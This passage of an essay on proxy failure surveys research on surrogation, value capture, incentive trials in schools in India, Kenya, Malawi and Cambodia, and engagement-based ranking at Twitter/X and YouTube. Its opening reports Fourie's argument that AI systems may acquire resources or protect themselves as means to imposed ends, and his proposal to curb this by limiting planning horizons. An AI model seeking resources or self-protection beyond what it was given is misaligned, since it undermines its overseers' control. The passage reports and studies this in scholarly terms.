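Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, gives a reason to look for a system's purpose in the people who make and use it. Aristotle thought that an oak has ends of its own, such as growing and reproducing, whereas a bed is for sleeping on only because people make it and use it for that. Fourie classes AI systems with the bed, because people impose ends on them through design, training and use.

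Once somebody has imposed an end, some means become necessary for achieving it, as a house needs bricks and beams. Aristotle called this hypothetical necessity. Fourie uses it to explain why a system might acquire resources or protect itself even though nobody asked it to. He concludes that people should manage such tendencies, for example by reducing how far ahead a system plans, because the tendencies can't be removed the way software bugs can.

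On his account, a system may also have no single purpose to infer, because different people can impose different ends on it. A developer may have trained the theatre's system to please its users, a ticketing company may have adapted it to increase booking fees, and the theatre may then have told it to fill the seats. Fourie says that such ends can align, conflict or partly overlap, but he gives no rule for choosing between them. The designers of a system that infers purposes still have to decide whose purpose it should infer, and if they chose the ticketing company's, the system could infer it perfectly and still keep booking tribute bands.

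## Studies of people and schools that work to a measure

People who work to a target can usually find out what it is for, which gives them an advantage over the theatre's system. But when psychologists and accounting researchers explained to people exactly what a number stood for, many still pursued the number rather than what it stood for.

### Working for points

In *Medium Maximization*, Hsee, Yu and colleagues (2003) studied what they call a *medium*, a token such as points that people receive for their effort and exchange for something they want. In one experiment, they offered students a choice between six minutes of work for a gallon of vanilla ice cream and seven minutes for a gallon of pistachio. About three quarters chose the shorter job, which makes sense because most people prefer vanilla.

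A second group chose between the same jobs but earned points, 60 for the shorter job and 100 for the longer one. Students could exchange 50 to 99 points for vanilla, but they needed 100 for pistachio. The real choice hadn't changed, since six minutes still led to vanilla and seven to pistachio. Yet more than half of this group chose the longer job and took the pistachio. According to a summary of the paper, three other studies in it found similar effects.

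Hsee and colleagues say that the points created an illusion of advantage, because 100 looks better than 60 even when it buys something worse. A medium can also create an illusion of certainty. If a worker earns 100 points that buy a raffle ticket, she can be sure of the points and may forget that she probably won't win the raffle. A medium can also hide diminishing returns. If every hour of work earns 10 points, but the first 10 buy five songs, the next 10 buy three and the next 10 buy one, the third hour earns as many points as the first but only one song instead of five.

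The experimenters had told the students what their points would buy, but the points still affected their choices. A more flattering explanation may be that the students took the higher price as a sign that the pistachio was better, as people often do with wine. This wouldn't explain why somebody works a third hour for one song when she can see exactly what her points buy.

### Treating the measure as the strategy

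Companies often have strategies that they can't quantify directly, such as keeping customers satisfied, so they give managers a measure, such as a customer survey score. *Lost in Translation* (Choi, Hecht and Tayler, 2012) introduced the term *surrogation* for acting as though such a measure were the thing it represents. A manager who surrogates treats a higher score as if it were higher satisfaction.

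Their explanation draws on work by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Shane Frederick, who proposed that people faced with a hard question often answer an easier one without noticing. A manager asked which plan will please customers more may instead answer which plan will raise the score more. Choi and colleagues predicted that managers would surrogate most when their pay depended on a single measure of a strategy, and less when it depended on several measures of the same strategy. Two experiments supported both predictions.

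Using several measures may therefore help even when they all omit the same thing, although in the formal models a second proxy helps only if it covers something the first omits. A manager whose two satisfaction scores disagree can hardly believe that both *are* satisfaction, so the disagreement reminds her that they are proxies.

Surrogation is hard to separate from self-interest, because a manager whose bonus depends on the survey has a reason to raise the score even if she knows that it isn't the same as satisfaction. But self-interest can't fully explain the results of the 2012 experiments, in which people continued to surrogate when the researchers removed the bonus, and also when maximising the measure would cost them money.

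It could explain the results of a related experiment in Akinyele's *The Effects of Incentive Systems and Organizational Culture on Strategy Surrogation* (2019). He asked 80 online workers to imagine running a town's water treatment plant and to choose one of nine cheaper ways to treat the water. All nine kept the water within acceptable limits but could lower its quality, and the instructions warned that lower quality could seriously affect very old, very young or sick people. Half the participants received a fixed bonus, and the others received 20 per cent of whatever they saved.

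On a nine-point scale of surrogation, based on the option each person chose, the fixed-bonus group averaged 4.56 and the group with a share of the savings averaged 6.98, a large difference of about one standard deviation. But somebody who understood the risk and wanted the money would make the same choice as somebody who had confused saving money with running the plant well. Akinyele also told half the participants that the city council wanted the largest possible savings regardless of its consultant's warnings, and the other half that the council would take warnings into account. This made no significant difference, although with 40 people in each half, the experiment could easily have missed a small effect.

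Money may not be necessary for surrogation. A seminar paper, *Surrogation*, reports that giving managers a measure was enough to make them surrogate, and finds support for the idea that surrogating takes less mental effort than keeping the strategy in mind. Brain scans in *An fMRI Investigation of the Neurocognitive Processing of Measures and Strategic Objectives* fit this idea. Brain regions that respond more strongly to concrete words than to abstract ones also responded more strongly to phrases about measures than to phrases about strategies. Surrogation was less common when brain activity was greater and answers were slower. This is only a correlation, and people who think longer may care more about getting the task right, but it suggests that surrogation is a mistake people can avoid with some effort.

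### Keeping the strategy in mind

In *Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems* (2013), Choi, Hecht and Tayler found that managers surrogate less when they help choose the strategy. To their surprise, they did not find that deliberating about the strategy had the same effect. They conclude that taking part in the choice appears to be both necessary and sufficient to reduce surrogation. That is a strong conclusion to base partly on not finding an effect, since deliberation might help a little, or help more when it lasts longer.

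Their result fits Schmidtz's distinction between the reasons for choosing an end and the reasons for pursuing it. The manager who chose seats as a target remembers what she wanted them for. An assistant who only attended the meeting may not remember those reasons as well. But people can also become attached to a strategy because they chose it, and that attachment could make it harder to admit that the strategy itself is bad.

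Explaining decisions also seems to help. Jeremiah Bentley's *Decreasing Operational Distortion and Surrogation through Narrative Reporting* (2019) found that people paid according to one measure distorted their decisions to raise it. They then came to believe more strongly that the measure drove the outcome it stood for, which is surrogation, possibly because it is uncomfortable to act against your own beliefs. Letting people explain their decisions in words reduced both the distortion and the surrogation. The effect was larger for people who strongly prefer to be consistent.

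This suggests that the confusion can follow the behaviour instead of causing it. A box-office clerk might start giving away tickets just to meet his target, knowing that this does little for the theatre, and after a year sincerely believe that a good theatre is simply a full one. The trustee's questions might have kept him from coming to believe this, because he would have had to say what the free tickets were for.

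The design of a measuring system can also affect surrogation. *Reducing Strategy Surrogation* (2023) tested flexible performance measurement systems in an experiment on product innovation. Flexibility lowered surrogation when the business environment was more dynamic and when investment decisions had opportunity costs, so that choosing one investment meant giving up another. People may see more easily that a measure is only a stand-in when they can adjust it, as officials at the Bank of England did when they began watching several measures of money.

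In a field study with 27 executives and middle managers, Jeff Reinking and his colleagues found that executives designed dashboards to encourage surrogation, so that staff would treat the measures as the strategy. The managers below them believed this improved performance, though managers' beliefs about their own performance are weak evidence. The practice can still be sensible. A clerk selling tickets over the phone doesn't need to think about the town's dead on every call, as long as somebody remembers what the tickets are for and notices when selling more of them stops helping.

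In *Don't Let Metrics Undermine Your Business* (2019), Michael Harris and Bill Tayler discuss Wells Fargo, an American bank whose strategy was to build long-term relationships with its customers. The bank tracked this by *cross-selling*, the sale of further products to existing customers, and employees opened accounts that customers had never asked for. Harris and Tayler attribute this to surrogation, in which people treat a measure as if it were the strategy it tracks. Surrogation may well explain why executives stayed committed to the measure, but it explains what the employees did less convincingly. Somebody who secretly opens an account in a customer's name is unlikely to think he is building a relationship, and is more likely to be worried about his sales figures.

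### Value capture

These experiments are short, but people may work to the same measure for decades. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, in *Value Capture* (2024), describes how this can change what they care about. Someone with rich and subtle values enters a setting that offers simplified versions of them, usually as numbers, and starts to reason from those instead. She might buy a step counter to improve her health and end up caring mostly about steps, or go to university to understand history and end up caring mostly about grades.

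Surrogation is mistaking a measure for the thing it measures, so pointing out the mistake might cure it, but a value-captured person need not be mistaken about anything. She may know that walking 10,000 steps on a sore knee is bad for her, and do it because she now cares more about the count than about her health.

Nguyen objects partly to institutions shaping our values. People normally adjust their values to fit their own circumstances, but an institution designs a metric to work for everybody, so a person who adopts the metric stops making those adjustments. Neth agrees that something goes wrong in these cases but finds it unclear what, since proxies are also useful, so he looks for the harm in the outcomes. In one of his examples, a university department maximises its number of publications. It does more research at first, but its members have limited time and end up flooding journals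 with variations of the same paper.

For Neth, the problem begins when the research gets worse. Nguyen could object earlier, when the members stop asking what good research would be and let the count decide, even if the count is still doing some good. His objection is strongest where working out what to value is part of the activity, as it is in scholarship and theatre. It matters less for a target such as keeping the stage lift working, which most people would happily leave to an engineer. Nguyen supports his account with familiar cases, not experiments, so it doesn't show how often people's values change in this way. The ice-cream study can't show this either, because the students may have forgotten about points as soon as they left.

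### A pressure common to brains, schools and peacocks

John, Caldwell and colleagues (2023) propose in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* that one mechanism produces all these cases. They argue that whenever people or processes reward or select things by an imperfect proxy for a goal, this creates pressure that tends to make the proxy a worse approximation of the goal. One of their examples is teaching to the test. If schools treat test scores as a target, teachers may coach pupils for the test, and the scores then become a worse measure of how good the education is.

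This can happen without anybody responding to an incentive. Suppose no teacher changes how she teaches, but the school keeps the teachers whose pupils score highest and lets the others go. Those who already coached their pupils for the test will tend to stay, so after ten years the school will have more coaching. Peacocks' tails can change in a similar way. If peahens prefer showy tails because healthy males usually have them, evolution will also favour any male that can grow a showy tail without being healthy.

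John and colleagues use "proxy failure" more broadly than Neth, who took the term from them. They apply it to any such divergence between the proxy and the goal, and note that the failure is often only partial. A school could have proxy failure by their definition while its pupils were still learning more each year.

Their claim describes a tendency, so it applies widely. But it is hard to test, because we can blame the pressure when a proxy goes bad and assume something opposed the pressure when it doesn't. To predict what will happen at a particular school, we would need to know how strongly teachers depend on the scores, how easily they can raise them without teaching better, and who would notice if they did.

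In *It's the biology, stupid! Proxy failures in economic decision making*, a commentary on their article, Sacco (2024) looks to the brain for the source of many economic proxy failures. Bursts of dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, signal a *reward prediction error*, the difference between the reward an animal got and the one it expected. They don't simply register pleasure, which economists in the utilitarian tradition assumed people seek. If your morning coffee is better than you expected, the signal is positive and you learn to value the coffee more. Once the coffee is exactly as good as you expect, the signal fades.

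Some drugs trigger dopamine directly, so the signal doesn't fade as it normally would, and the brain keeps learning that the drug is better than expected. Sacco argues that companies now engineer products to exploit the same weakness, while many economists regard the sales as evidence that consumers are getting what they want. He proposes rewarding goals such as wellbeing and sustainability directly. But rewarding wellbeing would require measuring it, and the measure would be another proxy. His stronger suggestion is that bodies regulate many things at once, such as temperature, energy and rest, and that economists should model people as balancing several needs instead of maximising one quantity.

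### When a proxy has become a goal

In another commentary, *Behavioral proxies compete by the time courses of their rewards*, Ainslie (2024) questions whether we can always tell a failed proxy from an ordinary goal. Ainslie points out that natural selection is too slow to guide the choices people make within one lifetime. People pursue what rewards them, and the link between reward and reproduction is only historical. Birth control, for example, improves people's lives and reduces the number of their offspring. The brain also rewards addictions in the same way as sensible choices, so we can't tell them apart by the reward alone.

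Ainslie proposes looking at how preferences change over time. He would call an addictive proxy a "hijacker" if it produces a preference that is only temporary. One way this can happen is through *hyperbolic discounting*, in which people overvalue whatever is close. In the usual formula, a reward of size *A* that is *D* days away has a present value of

*A* / (1 + *kD*),

where *k* measures impatience. Suppose that *k* is 2, that a drink on Friday night is worth 5, and that a clear head on Saturday is worth 10. On Monday the drink has a present value of 0.56 and the clear head 0.91, so a woman plans to stay sober. On Friday night the drink is worth 5 and the clear head only 3.3, so she drinks. On Saturday she wishes she hadn't. If she discounted by the same percentage for every day of delay, her preference would never reverse. Ainslie also mentions a second cause, a sudden burst of appetite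 that people fail to anticipate when they plan.

Ainslie says that if the preference for the drink never reversed, we could distinguish it from a normal goal only by an eventual harm to evolutionary fitness. Fitness is a poor standard for most purposes, as his own example of birth control suggests. Richardson's test of fit doesn't solve the problem either, since the tired manager would pass it. For one person's private aims, Ainslie may be right that a stable proxy has become a goal. We could still criticise it, but only by arguing that it is a bad goal.

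An organisation is in an easier position, because some people can pursue the proxy while others are responsible for the purpose. Even if the clerk cares about attendance for thirty years and never regrets it, the trustees can still ask whether attendance serves the theatre's purpose.

Ainslie adds that a proxy can become a goal because it makes a good story. One example is the belief that Matisse painted the picture on your wall. He compares such proxies to paper currencies, which need protection from inflation because anybody could print more. A proxy that predicts nothing has to be easy to recognise and stand out from its rivals. First place in a school league table meets both conditions, because everybody understands it and only one school can have it.

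### The hours that make a unit

Schools are a good place to study proxies because researchers can often measure learning separately from the target. One of the oldest educational targets in the United States is time spent in class. In 1905 the industrialist Andrew Carnegie gave $10 million for college professors' pensions. The Carnegie Foundation for the Advancement of Teaching, which managed the money, had to decide which institutions counted as colleges. One condition was that they require applicants to have completed 14 units of high-school work. A *Carnegie unit* came to mean about 120 hours of class in one subject over a year.

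Colleges wanted the pensions, and high schools wanted their pupils to get into college, so the unit spread quickly. In a 1910 report for the foundation, the engineer Morris Cooke proposed a similar "student hour" for comparing the costs of university teaching. American colleges still count progress towards a degree in credit hours.

The unit solved a problem for admissions officers, who couldn't tell what "two years of Latin" meant at an unfamiliar school, whereas 240 hours was at least a definite amount. But a pupil can sit through the required hours of algebra without learning any. Although nobody chose the unit because it measured learning, schools later used it to decide who had learned enough to graduate, much as the theatre's new directors kept a seat target they had found in the paperwork.

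Reformers want schools to set what pupils must learn and let the time vary. New Hampshire began moving its high schools towards credit for demonstrated mastery in 2005. *The Carnegie Unit* (Silva, White and Toch, 2015), a report for the Carnegie Foundation, accepted that the unit is a crude measure of learning but found it still useful as a common standard and a guarantee of some teaching time, since poor schools might offer fewer hours if nobody required them. The foundation has since pushed to replace the unit, and in 2023 it began working with the testing company ETS on ways to assess skills such as communication and collaboration, including skills that pupils learn outside class.

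Replacing hours with assessments would bring the proxy closer to its purpose, but it would also give schools something to coach for. A school can't easily fake 120 hours of class, but if it were under pressure to certify "collaboration", it could probably find an easier way than teaching pupils to collaborate.

### Paying teachers and pupils to turn up

Time in class can still be a useful target when there is too little of it. Esther Duflo, Rema Hanna and Stephen Ryan (2012), in *Incentives Work*, studied small schools in rural Rajasthan, India. Each school had one teacher, employed by a charity, and the teachers were often absent. In randomly chosen schools, the charity gave the teacher a camera that stamped each photograph with the date and time. A pupil photographed the teacher and the class at the start and end of each day. A day counted only if the photographs were at least five hours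 apart and showed enough children.

A teacher received 500 rupees for a month with up to 10 days that counted and 50 rupees for each further day. Unannounced visits showed that teachers were absent 42 per cent of the time in the comparison schools and 21 per cent in the schools with cameras. Pupils' test scores in the schools with cameras rose by 0.17 standard deviations relative to the comparison schools, although the charity paid nothing for them.

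Visitors found that the teachers who were present were as likely to be teaching as those in the comparison schools, even though they could have turned up for the photographs and done nothing in between. In a school with one teacher, no lesson can happen without her, and her presence was the part of teaching most often missing. The trial is good evidence that an incomplete target can serve its purpose in those conditions. It doesn't show what would happen if the charity kept raising the reward until teachers came in when they were ill.

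Programmes that raise school enrolment have had more mixed results. In *School Enrollment, Selection and Test Scores*, Deon Filmer and Norbert Schady (2009) studied scholarships for poor children in Cambodia. The scholarships raised enrolment and attendance by about 25 percentage points, but eighteen months later Filmer and Schady found no evidence that the money had improved the recipients' mathematics or vocabulary.

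They suggest that the children who attend only because of a scholarship may be those who expected to gain least from school. Weak teaching could produce the same result. In either case, the relation between attendance and learning among children already in school was a poor guide to how much the children brought in by the scholarship would learn. This resembles the extremal variant of Goodhart's law.

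Sarah Baird, Craig McIntosh and Berk Özler (2011), in *Cash or Condition?*, separated the effect of money from the effect of an attendance target. In a randomised trial in Malawi, some adolescent girls received cash only if they attended school regularly, while others received cash with no conditions. Both kinds of payment reduced dropout, but the effect of unconditional cash was only 43 per cent as large. The girls paid to attend also did better on a test of English reading than those who received unconditional cash, so learning rose along with attendance.

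But the girls who received unconditional cash had much lower rates of teenage pregnancy and marriage. The whole difference came from girls who had dropped out of school, who kept receiving money only if their payments didn't depend on attendance. A government that cared only about schooling would choose the condition, but one that also wanted to protect girls from early marriage would face a trade-off. Attendance figures and reading scores don't measure that trade-off, because the girls who lost the most under the condition were no longer at school.

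### Student ratings and later grades

Universities often judge teaching by asking students to rate it. It is hard to check whether these ratings reflect the quality of teaching, because good students may choose popular professors and lenient markers may get higher ratings. Scott Carrell and James West (2010), in *Does Professor Quality Matter?*, avoided both problems by studying the United States Air Force Academy, which randomly assigns students to professors in its core courses and gives all students in a course the same exams. Students must also take more advanced courses in related subjects, so their later grades show how well the first course prepared them.

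Professors whose students did unusually well in the introductory course tended to receive better ratings, but those students tended to do worse in the advanced courses. On average, less experienced professors were better at raising grades in their own course, and more experienced professors were better at preparing students for the advanced courses.

Higher ratings therefore went with more learning as measured by the exam at the end of the course, but with less as measured by performance a year or so later. Some professors may have concentrated on what the exam would cover while others taught the subject more deeply, or a difficult first course may have made students work harder afterwards. The grades alone don't show which explanation is right. The study also covers one unusual institution, with small classes and military discipline, so the pattern may be weaker elsewhere. Still, the result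 is a concern for any university that promotes staff on their ratings.

### Feeling that you have learned

Students can also misjudge how much they learned from a single class. In *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning in response to being actively engaged in the classroom*, Louis Deslauriers, Logan McCarty and colleagues (2019) randomly divided students in an introductory physics course at Harvard into two groups. One group listened to a polished lecture, while the other worked through the same material by attempting problems in small groups with the instructor's help. The groups swapped methods for the next topic, so every student experienced both. After each class, the students reported how much they felt they had learned and then took a test.

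Students scored nearly half a standard deviation higher after working on problems than after a lecture, but rated how much they had learned a little over half a standard deviation lower. Deslauriers and colleagues suggest that a fluent lecture makes the material seem easy, while struggling with a problem feels like failing to understand it. A university that chose its teaching methods by how much students felt they had learned would have kept the lecture.

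Ratings and performance on the first exam moved together at the Air Force Academy, but at Harvard, feelings and performance moved in opposite directions on the same day. Delayed harm therefore can't be the whole explanation for why satisfaction fails as a measure of learning. The cause of the satisfaction seems to matter. Some students are pleased because they have learned to solve the problems, but students can be equally pleased by a lecturer who makes the problems look easy.

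When the Harvard instructors explained early in a later course that effort can make learning feel worse than it is, most students said afterwards that their view of active learning had improved. Explaining why the feeling misleads may therefore make it less harmful, though the evidence is again the students' own reports.

### When the test becomes the target

These studies use test scores as the independent check on attendance and satisfaction, but test scores are also a proxy. A twelve-question physics test doesn't measure whether students will remember the material in June or want to take another course, and a vocabulary test in Cambodia doesn't measure what a child gains from having friends at school. The tests worked as a check partly because nobody in the classroom had much reason to manipulate them, since the charity in Rajasthan, for example, paid for photographs rather than test scores.

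In *Teacher Incentives*, Paul Glewwe, Nauman Ilias and Michael Kremer (2010) report a trial in Kenya in which primary schools could win prizes for their teachers based on pupils' results in district exams. Schools were penalised for pupils who missed the exams. Scores rose on the exams that counted towards the prizes but not on other exams. Teachers attended no more often and set no more homework, but they held more sessions to prepare pupils for the exams.

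If the researchers had looked only at the rewarded exams, they would have concluded that the prizes improved education. They learned otherwise from a second set of exams that carried no prizes. Those exams would have stopped being useful as a check once prizes were attached to them too.

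## Attention and satisfaction as targets of online services

Companies that run social networks, video sites and chatbots have mainly targeted attention and satisfaction, the two things the theatre's manager named when the trustee asked what full seats were for. The companies record what people click, how long they watch and which answers they rate highly. They rarely have anything like Kenya's second set of exams to check their targets against, so they have to guess from these records whether the service helped anyone.

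BBC R&D's *Is the tech industry measuring the right things?* traces attention measures back to broadcasting, where audience figures helped sell advertising and justify spending on programmes. Online companies adopted them, partly because attention is easy to record. As with the Carnegie unit, people chose a measure for one purpose and then used it for another. BBC R&D would keep these measures but doesn't think they are enough, because they show only how many people saw something and for how long.

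### From predictions to a score

When someone opens a social network, a ranking system orders the list of posts they see, called the *feed*. A trained model predicts how likely the person is to like each post, reply to it, share it and so on. For each post, the system multiplies each prediction by a fixed weight and adds up the results, then puts the posts with the highest totals first.

In 2023, Twitter published the weights it used to rank posts. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, called this the first time a major social media platform had done so. The company, now called X, released much more of its code in August 2026, as Kumari reported in *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post by someone who used AI to help read the new code, lists weights of 0.5 for a like,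 5 for a reply, 20 for copying the link, 0.004 for each second of viewing, and −234 for reporting the post.

Suppose the system has to rank two posts for a woman in the theatre's town. One has photographs of a rehearsal, and the other accuses the theatre of wasting the council's money. The real system makes about sixty predictions for each post and adjusts the total afterwards, but five are enough to show how it works:

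| Prediction | Weight | Photographs | Points | Accusation | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She likes it | 0.5 | 20% | 0.10 | 6% | 0.03 |
| She replies | 5 | 1% | 0.05 | 12% | 0.60 |
| She copies the link | 20 | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1% | 0.20 |
| Seconds of viewing | 0.004 | 5 | 0.02 | 20 | 0.08 |
| She reports it | −234 | 0% | 0 | 0.1% | −0.23 |
| Total | | | 0.27 | | 0.68 |

The accusation goes first, although she is much more likely to like the photographs. Most of the accusation's score comes from the predicted reply, and a furious reply earns as many points as a grateful one. A small prediction error could also change the order. If the predicted chance of a report were 0.3 per cent instead of 0.1 per cent, the accusation would score about 0.21 and the photographs would go first.

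These weights multiply predictions of what one person will do, not counts of what other people have done. Many users were therefore wrong to believe that one report cancels out 468 likes. Reports are so rare that a small weight on them would make no difference to the ranking, and likes have a low weight partly because they are common.

The company can change the weights at any time. According to CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, documentation released with the 2023 code gave a like half the weight of a retweet and a reply 27 times the weight of a retweet, so a reply counted 54 times as much as a like. In the 2026 code, a reply counts ten times as much as a like. Somebody chose both ratios, and neither follows from what users said they wanted.

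Narayanan worries most about systems that predict things people do without deciding to, such as pausing on a post as they scroll. He says ranking by these predictions will amplify trashy content that people can't help staring at, even if they would never share it.

### When more engagement means less value

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) model this worry in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*. They start with a party where a guest has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host could conclude that she loves chips and refill the bowl, but she may be hoping that he will take it away. If she had emptied a bowl of salad, refilling it would probably have been right. A company reasons like a host who refills the chips when it treats *engagement*, the clicks and time people give it, as evidence of what they want. Economists call this assumption revealed preference.

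In the model, a user watches videos one after another. If a video appeals to her impulsive side, which happens with probability *p*, she goes on to the next one without considering whether to stop. Otherwise her reflective side decides whether she continues. Kleinberg and colleagues call *p* the *moreishness* of the videos.

Her reflective side gets an average value of *v* from each video until it has had enough. After each video, there is a probability *q* that it still wants more. Every video also costs her *W*, the value of whatever else she could have been doing. She therefore watches 1/(1 − *q*) videos on average while her reflective side is interested, and then another *p*/(1 − *p*) because she can't stop. This gives

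videos watched = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

value to her = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*).

She can predict all this before she opens the app, and if the value would be negative, she doesn't open it. Suppose *q* is 0.8, *v* is 2 and *W* is 1, and the company makes its videos steadily more moreish:

| Moreishness (*p*) | Videos watched | Value to her |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
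| 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

A company sees a user's sessions double in length, and then the user suddenly deletes the app. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only the moreishness of the content changes (how strongly it tempts the user to continue), the level that maximises engagement always leaves the user with a value of zero.

The company could also have reached ten videos a session by keeping the videos interesting for longer. With no moreishness and *q* raised to 0.9, she watches ten videos and gets a value of 10. The average session is equally long in both cases, so the company can't tell from session lengths whether it is giving her a great deal or nothing.

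Videos that are hard to stop watching are often more enjoyable too. Suppose each video's value to her rises with moreishness, so that *v* is 2 + 0.8*p*. She is then best off when *p* is 0.5, where she watches six videos and gets a value of 6. Engagement is highest when *p* is about 0.9, where she watches nearly fourteen and gets no value. Engagement is therefore a good guide to value only until *p* reaches 0.5, much like the seat count in Neth's model, which is also a good guide only at first.

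The company in this model cares only about making users happy. It fails because it misreads their behaviour, so replacing it with a charity wouldn't solve the problem. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that someone who wrote a browser plug-in to re-rank feeds for users' benefit would also have only engagement to go by.

The model makes the philosophical assumption that the reflective side's preferences are the user's real ones. This is plausible for chips, but reflection can also be wrong. A man who planned to spend the evening on Italian grammar and instead laughed at videos of dogs may have made a joyless plan. The model is also too optimistic because it assumes that the user predicts her own behaviour correctly, and so never chooses a session that she should expect to leave her worse off. Somebody who expects to watch five videos every night but watches fourteen could keep making herself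 worse off for years.

Experimenters can test whether social media makes people worse off by getting them to stop using it. Kleinberg and colleagues, citing Tromholt (2016) and Allcott and colleagues (2022), report that people induced to stop don't appear less happy, and some appear happier. If the experimenters pay people to stay away, the amount people demand is a second measure of what the network is worth to them.

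The two measures can disagree. Suppose a woman demands $100 to leave a network for a month, then reports that she felt slightly better without it. Her price suggests that she values the network highly, but her report suggests that it made her slightly worse off. She may have asked for so much out of habit, or because she overestimated how much she would miss it. But she may also care about knowing that her cousin has had a baby, whether or not the news improves her mood. The manager valued the mining play in the same way. A report of happiness can therefore cast doubt on the price without showing that it was wrong.

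### An audit of Twitter

If engagement misleads companies in this way, we would expect people to say they don't want some of what an engagement-based feed shows them. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, tested this prediction on 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. The researchers wrote down their hypotheses and main analysis in advance.

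Each participant installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter's ranking would have shown them. For comparison, the researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the participant followed, since an angry feed might only reflect a decision to follow angry people. Participants then saw both sets mixed in random order. For each tweet, they said what emotions the author expressed, how it made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. For political tweets, they also judged how partisan each was and whether it was hostile to the other side.

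The tweets that Twitter's ranking chose expressed more anger than the most recent tweets, by 0.47 standard deviations overall and 0.75 among political tweets. They were also more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents, each by 0.24 standard deviations. Participants felt worse about their opponents after reading them, by 0.17 standard deviations. Milli and colleagues got similar results when the language model GPT-4 labeled the tweets instead of participants, so the results don't depend only on how participants read other people's emotions.

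Participants wanted to see the tweets in the ranked feed only slightly more than the recent ones, by 0.06 standard deviations, and they wanted to see its political tweets less than the recent political ones, by 0.18. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the service with the ranked feed. The ranking therefore held people's attention for longer but did little to give them more of what they said they wanted, and for political tweets it gave them less. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports a newer study with a similar conclusion about X, that its ranking wrongly treats outrage as a sign of interest.

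Milli and colleagues found that with Twitter's ranked feed, participants reported feeling more of all four emotions the survey covered: happiness, anger, sadness and anxiety. They had expected the feed to make people happier and less angry, since Twitter would want them to come back. A company that measured only happiness would have counted the feed a success and missed the increases in the other three emotions.

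### Ranking by what people say they want

The obvious remedy is to rank tweets by how much people say they want to see them. Milli and colleagues tried this by building each participant a feed of the ten tweets they said they most wanted, out of the twenty or so they had seen. These tweets expressed more happiness and less anger, partisanship and hostility than those in Twitter's own feed.

But the new feed was less partisan and hostile mostly because it had fewer tweets from the reader's political opponents and less hostility towards the reader's own side. It had about as much hostility towards the opponents as before. The two feeds did not differ significantly in how they made readers feel about either side.

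Impulse doesn't seem to explain all the hostility. At least some partisans seem to want attacks on their opponents even after they stop to think, so reflection might not lead them to choose a fairer feed. A service that used considered answers instead of clicks would follow its users' wishes more closely, but they might hear less from people who disagree with them.

The experiment can't show what such a service would be like. It had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, and Twitter's engagement ranking had picked half of them. A larger pool might have included polite tweets from opponents that people would have liked to see. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, and they answered questions about each tweet, whereas people normally scroll past most of them. The audit also doesn't show lasting effects on anyone's opinions. Milli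 and colleagues cite experiments on Facebook and Instagram that found no significant effect of the ranking on people's feelings about their opponents over up to three months, though those experiments couldn't detect whether ranking changes what people write.

Milli and colleagues got better results with a small adjustment. People could answer only yes, no or indifferent, so many tweets tied, and the adjustment broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility towards opponents. This greatly reduced hostility without showing people more of their own side. It also added the judgement, which no participant had made, that hostility is worth avoiding.

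### YouTube changes its target

Companies have changed their own targets for similar reasons. YouTube's suggestions originally favoured videos that attracted clicks. In *YouTube Now: Why We Focus on Watch Time* (2012), YouTube explained that this rewarded videos people clicked on and then abandoned. A tennis fan looking for highlights of a Wimbledon match might click on four videos with promising titles and find only somebody talking about the match, but all four clicks would count as views.

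YouTube therefore began favouring videos that kept people watching. Views immediately fell by 20 per cent, but total viewing time rose. The fall in views suggests that many of the clicks counted under the old target had little value. The rise is much weaker evidence that the new target was right, because YouTube had just started to optimise for viewing time.

In 2012, YouTube made the assumption that Kleinberg and colleagues criticise. If people were watching more, it wrote, "it signals to us that they're happier with the content". It told video makers that it was optimising how much each video contributed to a longer viewing session, which is the quantity that misleads the company in their model. Some video makers had already cut their videos short so that viewers would finish them, and others had stretched theirs to collect more minutes. YouTube warned that both tactics might backfire.

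Fortune (2019) reported that critics inside and outside YouTube later said watch time rewarded outlandish and offensive videos, and that YouTube's parent company used such measures in deciding how to pay staff. *On YouTube's recommendation system* gives a milder reason for changing the measure again. Its author, who had spent over a decade building the system, admits that he stayed up late watching random videos when he could have been learning a language.

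The new target was "valued watchtime". YouTube asks some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars, and counts the time they spent on it only if they give it four or five. Most people don't answer, so the company trained a model to predict their ratings and tests it on real ratings kept out of the training data. This test measures how well the model predicts ratings, but not whether a five-star video benefited the viewer.

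Todd Beaupré of YouTube says the company wants to know how viewers feel as well as what they do, according to Search Engine Journal. By this measure, the man who believed the invented speeches in the mining play would count as a satisfied viewer.

YouTube found that ratings weren't enough either. It says that somebody may be very satisfied with a video claiming that the Earth is flat, but that it doesn't want to recommend such videos. It employs people to judge whether videos are accurate, misleading or harmful, consults doctors on medical ones, and trains a system to extend these judgements to the whole site. The judgements can override clicks, viewing time and star ratings. After YouTube began demoting this "borderline" material in 2019, the time Americans spent watching recommended borderline videos from channels they didn't subscribe to fell by 70 per cent.

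Such judgements don't always reduce the attention a company gets. When YouTube demoted tabloid-style videos, total watch time rose by 0.5 per cent over two and a half months. This fits the model, in which a change in content can raise both engagement and value. But these are YouTube's own figures, and outsiders can't easily check how much weight it gives to satisfaction. The Mozilla Foundation, a non-profit that campaigns on internet issues, argues that the evidence suggests YouTube still puts engagement ahead of people's wellbeing.

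### Facebook and meaningful interaction

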